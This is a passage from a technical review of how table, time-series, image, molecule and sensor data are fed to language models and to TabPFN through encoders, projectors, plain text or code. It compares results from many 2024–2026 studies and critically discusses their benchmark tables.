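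The vectors also helped more than a soft prompt did. When Long and colleagues replaced them with a soft prompt that had as many trainable weights, the language model scored 30.4% with hidden names, no better than with no soft prompt. So a projector can convey what a column is about, at least after this much training, but TNT doesn't show that it can convey exact cell values.

### TableGPT2 and its unreleased encoder

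Several of the same researchers at Zhejiang University then built TableGPT2, a much larger system that combines an encoder like TNT's with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. Su and colleagues trained the language models further on 86 billion tokens, mostly program code, and then on 2.36 million examples, many of them questions about tables. They report that the version with 7 billion weights improved on comparable open models by an average of 35%, and the version with 72 billion by 49%.

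The published results don't support Wu and colleagues' presentation of TableGPT2 as a success for table encoders. Su and colleagues did not report a comparison of TableGPT2 with and without its encoder, so the gains could come from the extra training of the language model. They state that the language model works well without the encoder on most existing benchmarks, and recommend adding the encoder for ambiguous questions, irregular tables and missing column names. TNT's vectors helped most when column names were missing.

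The TableGPT2 team released only the language model and described the encoder as "under preparation". According to the model card, Zhejiang University's *TableGPT2-7B*, the public version takes tables as text. The card's example prompt contains a table's first five rows and a request for Python code to answer a question about the table. The team's collection page, Hugging Face's *TableGPT2*, last updated in December 2025, lists two language models but no encoder.

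The second of those models, the successor *TableGPT-R1* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), has no table encoder. It is Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning to write Python code, run it and read the results before answering. The model receives either a text description of the table or only the location of the file, which it then has to open and inspect. On 620 questions about business and other real-world tables, it scored 80.0% when given the first rows as text and 82.7% when given only the file's location. Code handles the difficulties that table encoders were meant to solve. It retrieves exact values, it can look up rows by content in any order, and the language model never has to read the whole table.

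### Text and encoders in 2026

Serialised text, increasingly combined with code, is the leading approach in 2026. In Li and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.8% on WikiTableQuestions from text alone, without training on the dataset. TAMO reached 45.8% with a fully trained Llama 2 and 56.9% with a frozen Llama 3.1. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than either Llama model, so the comparison is weak evidence about encoders themselves, but using a better language model has clearly helped more than adding an encoder.

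Researchers are still developing table encoders, mostly to supplement text. Like RoTA, *H2Table* (2026) keeps the serialised table. It adds a fixed number of vectors before the table, which learned queries extract from a hypergraph encoder.

*Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering* (Varriale, Cucumides and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAB, a system that represents several linked tables as one graph. Columns that refer to the same thing, such as the city in two tables, share a single node. The question helps determine which information goes into the projected tokens. Varriale and colleagues argue that a summary made without the question wastes its limited space because it has to cover everything anyone might ask.

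With the language model frozen, GRAB did better than serialised text alone on 13 benchmarks, with the largest gains on questions that involve several tables. Its encoder receives only the range each number falls into, not the exact value. The projected tokens can help the language model find the relevant rows, but the model has to read the answer from the text.

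## Prediction from numerical tables

A reader can look up or calculate the answers to the questions in StructQA and Spider from the table, whereas prediction means estimating a value the table doesn't contain. Suppose a table lists the age, region, body mass index (BMI) and insurance bill of several thousand people. A reader can calculate the average bill in the southwest from the cells. To estimate the bill of a new customer, a 51-year-old man from the southwest with a BMI of 39.7, they first have to work out how bills vary with the other columns. The example comes from *TopBench* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 779 questions that require prediction.

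People have used specialized methods to make predictions from numerical tables for decades. Nearest neighbors, for instance, gives a new row the label of the most similar known rows, and gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

### Adding columns makes a language model worse

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could predict the labels of table rows when given other rows with their labels. The tables were plain text, with numbers in place of column names, and the model had to answer in one pass without running code. The researchers also ran eight classical methods on the same data.

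Garnelo and Czarnecki first checked whether Claude had already learned the datasets in training, since many of them appear in textbooks. They removed every row of one class from the labeled examples and asked Claude to classify the removed rows. A method that learns only from the examples can't produce the missing label, so it scores zero, as all eight classical methods did. Claude got the missing label right almost every time on the iris flower and breast cancer datasets, and often on two others. Garnelo and Czarnecki dropped these four datasets and four more on which no classical method beat guessing, which left 11 of the original 19.

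They scored accuracy $a$ relative to two reference points:

$$\text{score} = \frac{a - a_{\text{majority}}}{a_{\text{best}} - a_{\text{majority}}}$$

Claude averaged 0.42 on a scale where always guessing the most common class scores 0 and the best classical method on the original table scores 1. Garnelo and Czarnecki then tested five possible causes of this result.

| Possible cause | Test | Claude's result |
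|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move them apart until they are fully separate | Improves only to about 0.4, while the classical methods succeed |
| Plain text obscures the columns | Add the correct answer as an extra column | Nearly perfect at most widths, up to 60 columns |
| The numbers are too long | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No effect |
| Too many rows per request | Ask for a half or a quarter as many | 0.41 in both cases |
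| Too many columns | Mix the original columns into a varying number of new ones | Falls as columns are added |

For the last test, they multiplied each row by a random matrix, so that every new column was a mixture of all the original ones. More mixtures preserve more of the original information, so the classical methods held steady or improved as columns were added. Claude's score fell by about 0.009 per added column. With roughly 16 columns or more, Claude did no better than guessing the most common class on most datasets. The same happened when they spread 20 artificial two-column tasks over as many as 64 columns.

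The number of columns can't be the whole problem, since Claude had no trouble copying the right one out of 60. Random mixing spreads the useful information over all the columns, so this test measures how well the model combines them. In an ordinary table, one or two columns may contain most of that information, so the decline could be less steep.

The test of rows per request is also weaker than the others, because even the smallest requests covered several rows. Each request had to finish within 60 seconds, which limited how much the model could reason. Newer models may do better. *VRLLM* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than earlier models at classifying financial transactions without examples, although good predictions still required training on the task. But that test included column names, so a model could use general knowledge that Garnelo and Czarnecki had deliberately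 excluded.

### A resemblance to nearest neighbors

To find out how Claude makes its predictions, Garnelo and Czarnecki compared it with 252 versions of classical methods. In each of the 20 two-column tasks, Claude received 60 labeled points and classified a grid of 400 others. Its answers matched those of a Gaussian process, a method that tends to give nearby points the same label, on 91.6% of the grid, and those of the single nearest neighbor on 91.0%. The methods that agreed most with a second language model, Qwen3-235B, were also based on distance.

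On the larger tables, the best agreement was only 64.8%. Random variation may account for part of the drop, because the two-column comparison used the majority of ten answers for each point, while the larger-table comparison used single answers. Garnelo and Czarnecki also tested whether Claude behaves like a classical method that falls back on the most common class more often as columns are added. Allowing for this raised agreement by at most 0.64 points.

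They didn't test whether the model compares distances between rows but makes more errors as columns are added. This is plausible because the comparison takes so much arithmetic. In the sonar dataset, which has 60 columns and about 166 labeled rows per test, finding one row's nearest neighbor exactly takes nearly 10,000 subtractions.

A language model adds little even when a program finds the neighbors for it. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vote*, gave four open models the eight most similar labeled rows for each prediction. A distance-weighted vote among those rows averaged 85.50% accuracy over 19 datasets. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, averaged 85.26%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the vote, and the other three did significantly worse. Gemma helped mainly when the neighbors split evenly between labels, where it was 3.6 points more accurate than the vote.

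### What this means for projectors, and for models that run code

Garnelo and Czarnecki's study, which used no encoder or projector, shows a weakness of a language model that receives numbers as text. Claude could find and copy any column, so a projector that only delivered the same cells in another form would probably not help. An encoder that had already combined the columns might help, but the study did not test one.

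The weakness matters less when the model can run code, because it can leave the arithmetic to a program. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), coding agents received 250 labeled examples from each of seven datasets. They often wrote programs that searched for good rules instead of judging rows by reading them, and some tried to download existing machine-learning software. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both had error rates of about 23%. Open models can do this too. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested ten of them on four prediction contests, and their results improved on average when they had more time, up to 20 minutes.

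Code also lets a language model work with tables too large to read as text, as it did for TableGPT-R1. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that a table of 100,000 rows and 20 columns takes about 16 million tokens as text. That is far more than Claude can process at once.

### TabPFN, a network trained to predict

TabPFN is a transformer built for prediction from tables. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained it only on artificial tables, about 100 million of them. To make each table, their program generates a random network of causes and effects, in which each variable depends on others through a randomly chosen function, such as a small decision tree. The program feeds random noise through this network once for every row, then picks some of the variables as columns and one as the target. TabPFN receives the table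 with some of the target values hidden and is trained to predict them.

This teaches it a general procedure for learning from a table. Given a real table $D$ with labeled rows and a new row $x$, TabPFN approximates

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_m p(y \mid x, m)\; p(m \mid D)$$

where $m$ ranges over the mechanisms that could have produced the table. Suppose there are only two, equally likely at first. Mechanism A gives the new row a 90% chance of the label "yes", and B gives it 20%. If the labeled rows are four times as probable under A as under B, then A gets a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2, and the prediction is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$. TabPFN never computes the sum explicitly. It learns to output something close to the result in a single pass, without any training on the new table.

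Like TNT's encoder, TabPFN gives each cell its own vector and ignores the order of rows and columns. On tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest other classification methods, which Hollmann and colleagues had tuned for four hours. TabPFN's classification model has about 7 million weights, a thousandth as many as the smaller LLaVA.

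Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that the current version handles a million rows and 6,000 columns and ranks first on TabArena, a standard benchmark of 51 datasets. Carefully tuned conventional neural networks still do better on very large tables, and on tables where the rows to predict come from a later time or a different group, such as a new hospital. In medicine, TabPFN's advantage may be smaller than the company's benchmarks suggest. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that older methods do equally well there.

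### Projecting text into TabPFN

TabPFN was trained on numbers and categories, so it can't use the meaning of text such as a product review or a job description. In *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification*, Kang, Ram and colleagues (2026) classified rows by comparing vectors that a language model produced from their text. With 16 labeled examples from tables rich in text, their method reached 56.8% accuracy, compared with 54.3% for TabPFN and 50% for chance. On tables with more numbers, TabPFN did better, at 65.1% against 57.4%.

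Some researchers have therefore reversed LLaVA's arrangement by projecting text or images into TabPFN. The usual way to give TabPFN text is to turn each cell into a vector with a text encoder, find the 30 directions along which these vectors vary most, and add the position along each direction as a numerical column. This discards most of the vector. *Towards Pretraining Text Encoders for TabPFN* (Tajjar, Pfefferle and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reduction to 30 columns with a trained projector, the TabPFN Text Adapter, modeled on LLaVA's. The text encoder and TabPFN both stay frozen.

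The encoder turns a cell, with its column name in front, into 384 numbers. For classification, a linear layer converts these into five projected tokens of width 192, the width TabPFN uses. For regression, where the target is a number, a two-layer network produces a single token. Each token's projection starts from

$$W_i = W_{\text{enc}}\,R_i$$

where $R_i$ is a random matrix that mixes the 384 numbers into three, and $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the part of TabPFN's own input layer that handles three numerical columns. At the start, then, TabPFN receives each text token in the form of three ordinary columns. Starting from random weights instead made regression errors 3.6% larger.

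Tajjar and colleagues trained the projector on 50 real tables with text columns. The training signal comes from the target column, so any labeled table with text can serve as paired data, whereas LLaVA's alignment stage needed captions.

They also shuffled the 384 numbers at random during training, so the projector couldn't learn that a particular number stands for, say, a favorable review. It could only learn a general way to pass text vectors on, and TabPFN has to infer their meaning from the labeled rows of each new table. Gröger and colleagues describe a similar division of labor in LLaVA, but TabPFN does its part without changing its weights.

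Tajjar and colleagues tested the adapter on 13 other datasets. The first two columns below rescale the results on each dataset from 0 to 100. The best method scores 100 for classification and 0 for regression. The last column is the plain average of the regression errors, in standard deviations of the target.

| | Classification (higher is better) | Regression (lower is better) | Average regression error |
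|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN without the text | 0.0 | 81.2 | 0.655 |
| TabPFN with word frequencies | 56.8 | 54.7 | 0.627 |
| TabPFN with 30 numbers per text | 86.4 | 38.9 | 0.607 |
| TabPFN Text Adapter | 84.5 | 23.3 | 0.599 |
| ConTextTab | 97.7 | 32.9 | 0.603 |

ConTextTab is a table model trained with text from the start. The adapter's lead in regression is much smaller in the plain averages than in the rescaled ones, because rescaling magnifies small differences. The adapter had the lowest error on only two of the seven regression datasets, but was rarely far behind. In classification, it did slightly worse than the 30 numbers it was meant to replace. Tajjar and colleagues suspect that one fixed projector is too rigid, since different tasks depend on different parts of a text's meaning.

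### Projecting images into TabPFN

*MultiModalPFN* (Kim, Song and Kim, 2026) projects images as well as text. It keeps the image and text encoders frozen but fine-tunes TabPFN together with the projector for 100 steps on each dataset. The encoder supplies one summary vector per image. Up to 128 small networks each turn this vector into a token, and learned queries similar to those in BLIP-2 condense the results into fewer tokens.

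The condensing step addresses a problem of proportion. If $N_I$ image tokens and $N_T$ table tokens attract average attention weights of $c_I$ and $c_T$ each, the share of attention that goes to the image is about

$$\frac{N_I\,c_I}{N_I\,c_I + N_T\,c_T}$$

If every token received equal attention, 128 image tokens would receive 92% of the total beside the 11 table tokens of a skin-lesion dataset, and 24 image tokens would receive 69%. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of this imbalance by repeating the same 32 image tokens four times, which adds no information. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.4% without the condensing step, and from 84.1% to 83.6% with it.

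The table below gives accuracy on four datasets that combine images with tabular data. CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program, received the image vectors as ordinary columns.

| | Skin lesions | Breast masses | Breast calcifications | Pet adoption speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, table only | 82.2% | 71.3% | 73.3% | 36.3% |
| TabPFN, one linear projector | 83.5% | 66.2% | 74.2% | 37.2% |
| MultiModalPFN | 85.2% | 74.5% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
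| CatBoost | 80.4% | 78.3% | 72.1% | 38.7% |

A single linear projector, LLaVA's original design, gave small gains on three datasets but predicted breast masses less well than using no images. Unlike LLaVA's projector, it had to fit the whole image into one token. The full system did better than the table alone on all four datasets, although CatBoost was best on breast masses.

Adding text to the table also helped, but MultiModalPFN did worse than some competitors when the text contained most of the information. On clothing reviews it scored 66.3%, compared with 55.1% for the table alone and 72.1% for AutoGluon, a toolkit that combines many models automatically.

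TabPFN may not need a trained projector. *MulTaBench* (2026) collects 40 datasets, half with images and half with text. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 outperformed every method in the benchmark's published results while receiving text and images as 30 numbers each, the same simple compression that Tajjar and colleagues set out to replace. Improving the host model may have mattered more than improving the connection. Newer hosts can also make existing projectors obsolete. Starting with Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the model condenses each row into a single vector before comparing rows, so projectors made for earlier versions would at least need retraining.

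### Which model should host the other?

TabPFN is a better host than a language model when the answer is a value in a known column and there are labeled rows. It can compare those rows across many columns, which Claude could not do reliably without code. TabPFN may also work with a wider range of encoders, since MultiModalPFN uses DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. TabPFN only has to find differences between images that go with the labels, not name what the images show. Kim and colleagues didn't try CLIP's encoder, so text supervision might still help.

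TabPFN outputs only values and probabilities, so a language model has to be the host, or at least part of the system, when the user asks an open question or wants an explanation in words.

A language model can also use a table model without a projector, by calling it as a tool. In *TabFM-Auto* (2026), coding agents wrote programs that prepare data for TabFM, Google's counterpart to TabPFN, and process its output. The best of these programs also worked with other table models, raising TabPFN-3's Elo rating by 131 points. On the usual Elo scale, the improved system would win about 68% of comparisons with the original. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), which had agents suggest changes to existing models on 45 datasets, likewise concluded that agents complement specialized table models rather than replace them.

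To answer an ordinary user's question this way, the language model has to recognize that the question calls for a prediction. Ji and colleagues found that models often fail to do this, even when they can run code, and instead search the table for an answer that isn't there.

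## Time series, their plots and their descriptions

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as hourly temperatures or the voltage of a heartbeat. A language model can receive it as plain text, just as it can receive a table. A time series is also commonly drawn as a line plot, which any model that accepts images can process. Text and plots are therefore both alternatives to a projector for time series, and neither needs a new encoder.

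### Matching series, plots and captions

In *Time Series, Vision, and Language*, Yashwante and Yu (2026) tested whether the convergence that Huh and colleagues proposed for images and text extends to time series. Their main dataset, CaTS, has about 16,000 training examples from subjects such as air quality, crime and retail sales. Each example consists of a series, its line plot and a caption usually written by a language model.

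The researchers combined 26 pretrained encoders into 34 trios, each with one encoder for time series, one for images and one for text, and kept the encoders frozen. For each trio, they trained small two-layer networks to map the three outputs into a shared space of 1,024 dimensions. They applied CLIP's loss to all three pairings: series with plot, series with caption, and plot with caption.

Their simplest measure of success is the cosine margin, the average similarity of true pairs minus that of mismatched pairs. If a series has a similarity of 0.8 to its own plot and 0.1 on average to other plots, its margin is 0.7. For the Procrustes disparity, they rotated one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining error:

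$$\frac{\min_R \lVert XR - Y\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

$X$ and $Y$ contain the two sets of vectors, each shifted to have a mean of zero, and $R$ is a rotation. A perfect fit gives 0. They also used Huh and colleagues' measure of shared neighbors, with five neighbors per item.

Before training, the average angle between matching vectors from different encoders was close to 90°. Yashwante and Yu conclude that the encoders had not converged. But unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the angles would look the same even if two encoders arranged everything identically along different axes. Comparing each item's nearest neighbors in the two encoders avoids this problem.

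After training, series matched plots better than captions. The table gives averages for four of the trios.

| | Series and plot | Series and caption | Plot and caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine margin (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Procrustes disparity (lower is better) | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Nearest neighbors in common | 13% | 8% | 11% |

The match with plots was better in 31 of the 34 trios, and the three exceptions all used Moirai as the series encoder. Even the matches between series and plots were only approximate. In five trios that Yashwante and Yu tested on retrieval, the correct partner of a CaTS series or plot ranked first only 2% to 7% of the time. On heart recordings with 5,000 measurements each, it ranked first 20% to 31% of the time.

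### Larger encoders and longer captions

Larger encoders improved the match between series and captions more than the match between series and plots. From the twelve smallest trios to the ten largest, the average margin rose from 0.56 to 0.67 for captions and from 0.67 to 0.72 for plots. Yashwante and Yu stress that series still match plots better at large sizes, but the gap between the two margins fell from 0.11 to 0.05. Text encoders also grew far more than series encoders, up to 27 billion weights compared with 0.7 billion. When Yashwante and Yu enlarged only the series encoder in one trio, its matches with both plots and captions improved.

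Doubling the information in the captions made almost no difference. Yashwante and Yu measured information by how unpredictable the words $w_t$ of a caption are to the language model GPT-2:

$$-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

They trained on captions averaging about 230 words instead of 94, which raised this total from 417 to 870. The margin between series and captions fell from 0.57 to 0.56. They conclude that captions stop helping once they are rich enough.

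However, much of the information added in the longer captions may not have helped, because the prompt asked for the location, exact dates and comparisons with historical averages, none of which a series encoder receives. In another test, Yashwante and Yu kept the amount of information about the same but tied every statement to specific values and times. This raised the margin from 0.54 to 0.57 in the one trio they tried.

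### A plot is a redrawing of the same numbers

The match between a series and its plot may be unsurprising, since a program draws the plot directly from the series. Yashwante and Yu reply that a plot adds no information but makes hidden patterns visible. They also varied the line styles, colors and markers in plots of short series. The match didn't collapse, and it was better for these plots than for bare curves, so it can't depend on one particular arrangement of pixels. Captions describing the same patterns matched the series less well than the plots did.

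This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A plot in any style preserves nearly every value of the series, while a caption mentions only a few, so plots should have some advantage however good the encoders are.

### Trends have to be computed

Yashwante and Yu attribute the gap to how directly each form shows a pattern. The encoder has to compute a trend or an anomaly from many values in a series. For example, the series 12, 14, 13, 17, 19 rises overall, although it falls once. A plot shows the trend as a slope. A caption names the trend, but the word "rising" fits many different series. As their account predicts, including plots in the training improved the match between series and captions, apparently because the plots linked the two.

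Image encoders learn to recognize objects even though no single pixel identifies one, so the encoders' training may matter as much as the form of the data. The series encoders in the study learned to forecast or fill in missing values, without text. Among the small trios that used the text encoder E5, the margins between plots and captions were 0.72 to 0.73 with SigLIP 2, an image encoder trained with text, and 0.62 to 0.63 with image encoders trained without captions. No trio had a series encoder trained with text, so the results don't measure how much such training would help.

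### ChatTS: training on artificial series

Yashwante and Yu tested only whether vectors match, not whether a language model can write about a series. *ChatTS* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built to write about series. The model has no pretrained encoder. It cuts each series into short patches, and a five-layer network turns each patch into a projected token.

ChatTS rescales each series to run from 0 to 1 before encoding it. This removes the original values, so the prompt states the offset and scale as text. For a series that runs from 40 to 60, the offset is 40 and the scale is 20, so a rescaled value of 0.5 means 50.

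Captioned time series are scarce, so Xie and colleagues generated their own. Their program picks a trend, a repeating pattern, a noise level and local events such as spikes, then builds a series with exactly those properties. The descriptions are correct because they are based on the properties used to build the series. The researchers trained the network and all the weights of Qwen2.5-14B on 105,000 such examples, then on about 29,000 more varied questions and instructions.

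The table compares ChatTS with GPT-4o. The first two rows come from questions about real series, and all scores have a maximum of 1.

| | GPT-4o, numbers as text | GPT-4o, plots | ChatTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying patterns | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Giving values | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Reasoning | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

GPT-4o had no special training for these questions, so comparing it with ChatTS favors ChatTS. A fairer comparison is with a version that used the same language model and training data but received the series as text. That version did much worse than ChatTS overall and could hardly answer questions about several series at once, although it did better on some questions about noise. Xie and colleagues did not train an image model on plots of the same data.

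### OpenTSLM: sleep and heart recordings

*OpenTSLM* (2025) includes that comparison for medical data. Its simpler version, SoftPrompt, uses a small transformer and a projector to turn patches into tokens for the language model, which is adapted with LoRA. The other version uses cross-attention, as Flamingo does. The researchers trained both on artificial series first, then on real recordings with explanations of the correct answers. GPT-4o wrote the explanations from plots.

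The table shows the best F1 score for each method, in percent.

| | Simple patterns | Sleep stages from brain waves | Questions about heart recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers as text, fine-tuned | 84.5 | 9.1 | – |
| Plots, fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B | 94.9 | 18.6 | 26.2 |
| OpenTSLM, projected tokens | 97.5 | 69.9 | 33.7 |
| OpenTSLM, cross-attention | 94.1 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
| Cross-attention, frozen Chronos-2 encoder | 99.7 | 68.3 | 41.9 |

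The encoder's advantage is largest for long recordings. Ten seconds of a twelve-channel heart recording take 80,000 tokens as text, too many for the researchers to fine-tune on. The text score for sleep stages is very low partly because models failed to answer in the required format.

Chronos-2, a forecasting model trained without captions, did better in most cases than an encoder trained from scratch, with only a projection layer and the cross-attention system trained around it. Text supervision is therefore not essential here, at least when the rest of the system has enough training. But a pretrained series encoder doesn't always help. In *Beyond Tokenization* (2026), a trained linear map that turns each measurement into 384 numbers did about as well as the frozen forecasting model Time-MoE, and both did better than numbers written as text.

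### Plots win on a broader test

Results on the makers' own tests have not carried over well. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TSRBench*, collected 4,125 multiple-choice questions about series from 14 fields, covering perception, reasoning, prediction and decisions. In *Twice Upon a Time*, Zisling, Nochumsohn and colleagues (2026) compared these models on it:

| Model | Form of the series | Accuracy |
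|---|---|---|
| ChatTS 14B | Projected tokens | 33.5% |
| TS-Reasoner 7B | Projected tokens | 36.4% |
| TimeOmni-1 7B | Numbers as text | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Plots | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained on series | Plots | 45.2% |
| Zisling and colleagues' full model | Plots and a second picture | 53.2% |
| GPT-5 | Plots | 52.4% |
| GPT-5 | Plots and numbers as text | 55.6% |

An ordinary image model with no special training for series did better than both models with series encoders. *TS-Reasoner* (Yu, Zhao and Zhou, 2025), the closest of these to LLaVA, connects a frozen forecasting model to a language model through a single-layer projector and is trained in two stages, alignment and instruction tuning. Even this system depends on plots, because GPT-4.1 wrote 20,000 of its training captions from them. The researchers found that GPT-4.1 was much better at understanding plots than numbers.

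Zisling and colleagues' second picture shows the shape of a series without its scale. They cut the series into overlapping windows and made these the columns of an image, so that a repeating pattern appears as parallel stripes. The image encoder DINOv3 and a two-layer projector turn this image into 64 tokens. When both encoders received the plot instead, the model scored only 44.8%, so the gain doesn't come simply from having a second encoder.

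About two thirds of the gain comes from one of the fifteen tasks, predicting events, where accuracy rose from 21.7% with plots alone to 84.2% with both pictures. Qwen3-VL scored 30.6% on that task before any training on time series, so the training had apparently harmed the plot-only version. On the other fourteen tasks, the second picture added an average of about 3 points. Zisling and colleagues also designed their training questions to match the benchmark's tasks and answer formats, which the makers of the older models had not done.

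Other studies mostly agree that plots are a good choice. *BEDTime* (Sen, Gottesman and Qiu, 2025) tested 17 models on recognizing and writing descriptions of series. Image models were capable, dedicated time-series models fell short, and text-only models did worst. But the advantage of plots can be small. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 49.7% of questions about heart recordings correctly from plots and 42.1% from numbers, while GPT-4o scored 41.6% and 40.1%. GPT-4o's score with plots fell to 31.0% at half the resolution. *CaTS-Bench* (2025) found that adding a plot hardly improved most models' captions when the models already had the numbers as text.

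### Exact values

Plots and projected tokens are both unreliable sources of exact statistics. In *Decoupling Perception from Description*, Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built CGTime, which connects the frozen series encoder MOMENT to a 4-billion-parameter language model. They first kept the language model frozen while training the projector and a small encoder that takes in each channel's mean and spread, and later trained the language model too. A program computed the facts in the training captions, so the captions could not contain errors from misreading a series.

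CGTime scored 0.288 out of 1 on questions whose answer is a single statistic, such as the share of variation in several channels that follows one common pattern. The best competitor, GPT-5.4-nano, scored 0.244. Both scores are poor, given that Feng and colleagues' program computed these statistics exactly.

A language model that can call such a program needs an encoder less, if it uses the program well. In Xie and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o with analysis tools did worse than ChatTS, often because it chose the wrong tool. When they replaced the tools with artificial ones that always gave correct results, GPT-4o slightly outperformed ChatTS on questions about single series, but not on questions about several series together.

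## Motion sensors, molecules and gene expression

Xie and colleagues avoided the shortage of captioned time series by generating artificial series together with their descriptions. This is much harder for molecules and cells, because a correct description depends on chemistry or biology that a simple program can't supply. Such data can be sparse either because few examples come with text, as with molecules, or because most of the numbers in each input are zero, as in measurements of gene activity. Both kinds of sparsity could cause problems for a projector.

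### SEMI: adjusting a projector from a few examples

İnce, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models*, describe SEMI, a method for connecting a new encoder with as few as 32 paired examples. The encoders and the language model, Llama 3.1 8B, stay frozen. SEMI has three stages:

1. Train one two-layer projector for images, audio and video together, on about 694,000 captioned examples, 85% of them images.
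2. Train a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network. It receives a few examples from one modality, each with its text, and outputs a LoRA adapter for the projector's first layer. The language model then describes other inputs from that modality through the adjusted projector, and its errors determine how the hypernetwork's weights change.
3. For a new modality, give the hypernetwork the available examples, add the resulting adapter to the projector, and fine-tune the result on the same examples.

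The hypernetwork has to work with encoders that were not used in its training, but three modalities provide only a few encoders to train on. İnce and colleagues therefore imitate new ones by multiplying an encoder's vectors by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates or reflects them. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.6. A quarter turn changes them to $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, whose similarity is still 0.6. The numbers are different, as if another encoder had represented the same concepts along other axes.

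If the projector's first layer has the weights $W$ and now receives $Qx$ instead of $x$, the exact correction is to replace $W$ with $WQ^\top$, because

$$WQ^{\top}(Qx) = Wx$$

A LoRA adapter can usually only approximate this change, but that may be enough if the encoder's vectors vary mainly along a few directions, as CLIP's do. The hypernetwork has to infer the correction from the examples, using their texts as a fixed reference, because the vectors alone aren't enough to determine it. For the same reason, training-free projectors such as PORTAL depend on a language model that adapts afterward.

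Rotations only partly imitate the differences between real encoders, which also differ in which items they represent as similar. They still made a large difference for galaxies. In tests with a smaller language model and 32 galaxy captions, a version of SEMI without rotations scored 24.7 on CIDEr, while a version with rotations but without the texts scored 165.4. For satellite images, removing the rotations made almost no difference with 2,048 captions (201.2 against 201.0). The satellite encoder, RemoteCLIP, is text-supervised like CLIP, so it probably differed less from the encoders used to train the shared projector.

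### How many examples SEMI saves

İnce and colleagues report that a projector trained from scratch needs 64 times as much data to match SEMI with 32 examples. The table compares the two on five kinds of data. The first two rows show CIDEr scores, and the others show BLEU, which measures how many runs of up to four words a description shares with the reference text and has a maximum of 100. The last column uses the whole training set if it has fewer than 2,048 pairs.

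| | Pairs available | SEMI, 32 pairs | From scratch, 32 | From scratch, 128 | From scratch, 512 | From scratch, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 2,485 | 132.8 | 122.5 | 158.4 | 165.0 | 175.3 |
| Galaxies | 4,344 | 220.0 | 61.5 | 182.6 | 237.7 | 267.3 |
| Motion sensors | 1,670 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Molecules | 26,407 | 8.9 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 10.9 |
| Sound effects | 862 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 8.1 |

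The factor of 64 fits only molecules, where the projector trained from scratch overtook SEMI's score between 512 and 2,048 examples, or 16 to 64 times as many as SEMI used. For galaxies and motion sensors, the factor was between 4 and 16. For satellite images, it was below 4 with the encoder in the table but closer to 16 with another version of RemoteCLIP.

On satellite images, most of SEMI's advantage disappeared as the data grew. With nearly all the pairs, SEMI scored 210 to 218 across the three encoder versions, and fine-tuning the shared projector scored 190 to 218.

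SEMI's best result was on galaxy images. With 32 captions, it scored more than twice as high as the fine-tuned shared projector (220.0 against 94.0), and it stayed ahead with the full set. But the captions are unusually uniform. A language model without access to the images wrote them from annotators' answers to a fixed list of questions, such as how many spiral arms a galaxy has. A model can therefore raise its score considerably by learning the standard phrases.

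The motion sensor inputs are accelerometer and gyroscope readings, which a frozen encoder condenses into one vector of 720 numbers. With 128 examples, SEMI scored 15.7. The fine-tuned shared projector needed the whole training set of 1,670 examples to match that score. (İnce and colleagues give the number as 2,048, which is more than the set contains.) But the scores don't guarantee useful descriptions. For a recording of someone walking, SEMI's output described fluctuating values on three axes and a rotating body, but never mentioned walking. It did correctly identify a person standing still.

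**Molecules.** With 32 examples, the shared projector fine-tuned without the hypernetwork scored only 0.8, so the hypernetwork's adjustment clearly helped. With 8,192 examples, however, the same projector scored 19.3, ahead of SEMI's 17.2. İnce and colleagues trained each molecule system only once, and some of the results look noisy. For example, the score of the projector trained from scratch fell from 10.9 with 2,048 examples to 8.4 with 8,192. Even with 2,048 examples, SEMI made basic chemical errors, such as classifying a form of the neurotransmitter GABA as a glycerophospholipid, a type of fat.

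SEMI helped least with sound effects, where the encoder was new but the shared projector had already been trained on the same modality. With 32 examples, SEMI matched the fine-tuned shared projector, and with 128 it was slightly worse than all three alternatives. It did better than them only with 512 or more.

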